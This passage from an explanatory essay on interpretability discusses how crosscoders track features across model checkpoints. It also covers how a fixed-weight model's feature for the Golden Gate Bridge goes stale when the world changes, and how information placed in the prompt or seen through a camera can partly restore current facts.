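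Each rule settles in advance part of what researchers want to find out. Under inheritance, an element that gradually narrowed from bridges to suspension bridges to one bridge in San Francisco would count as the same feature throughout, even though its target changed twice. A crosscoder can't show such a change, because its elements have the same strength at every checkpoint. Instead, one feature would seem to fade while another grew. Minder and colleagues (2025) also found that crosscoders can wrongly present a feature as new in a fine-tuned model when the original model had it too.

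None of these rules mentions the target, so matching two features doesn't show that they track the same object. To show that, researchers would have to repeat the tests of the target at each checkpoint, for instance with indirect descriptions of the bridge and passages about the racehorse. The network could also keep tracking the bridge with a different feature, which a study that followed only the original feature would miss.

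### Fixed weights in a changing world

Once a model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed, while the things it learned about keep changing. Suppose the city paints the Golden Gate Bridge grey the day after training ends. The bridge feature will still activate for the name and for most descriptions, so it can still pick out the right bridge. But it will also still lead the model to predict "orange" for its colour, because the weights haven't changed.

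The feature can also stop tracking its object. If the city demolishes the bridge and gives its name to a new one, the feature will respond to texts about the new bridge and connect them with facts about the old one. The same problem often arises with titles. "The mayor of San Francisco" may refer to a different person after an election, but a model with fixed weights will still link the title to the mayor described in its training data.

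Fixed weights record facts from different dates, because the training data covers many years. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 2 answered many questions about changing facts with information from around 2019, although its training data ran to 2022. This happens because older facts have had longer to appear in writing.

New information in the input can restore some of the missing dependence. If the prompt contains a recent article describing the bridge as grey, the model can answer "grey". If the city had chosen green, the article and the answer would probably have been different too. The answer then depends on the bridge's present colour through the article's writer. This dependence covers only what the article mentions and lasts only while the article is in the input. In the next conversation, the model will answer "orange" again unless developers have trained it further on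 the change. Adding today's date helps much less, because the model can infer from it that some facts may be out of date, but not which ones.

With a live camera, a model's information about the bridge would not depend on a writer, and it could include changes that nobody has thought to report. But the camera would show the bridge only while the bridge was in view, and V-JEPA 2 did very badly when tested on what a model retains after the camera turns away.

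In both cases, the model has to connect the new information with the right object. Researchers could test this much as they would for facts taught by further training. They could put an article in the prompt that describes the grey bridge without naming it, and then ask about the Golden Gate Bridge by name. If the article is instead about a grey replica in another city, the model's answer should not change.
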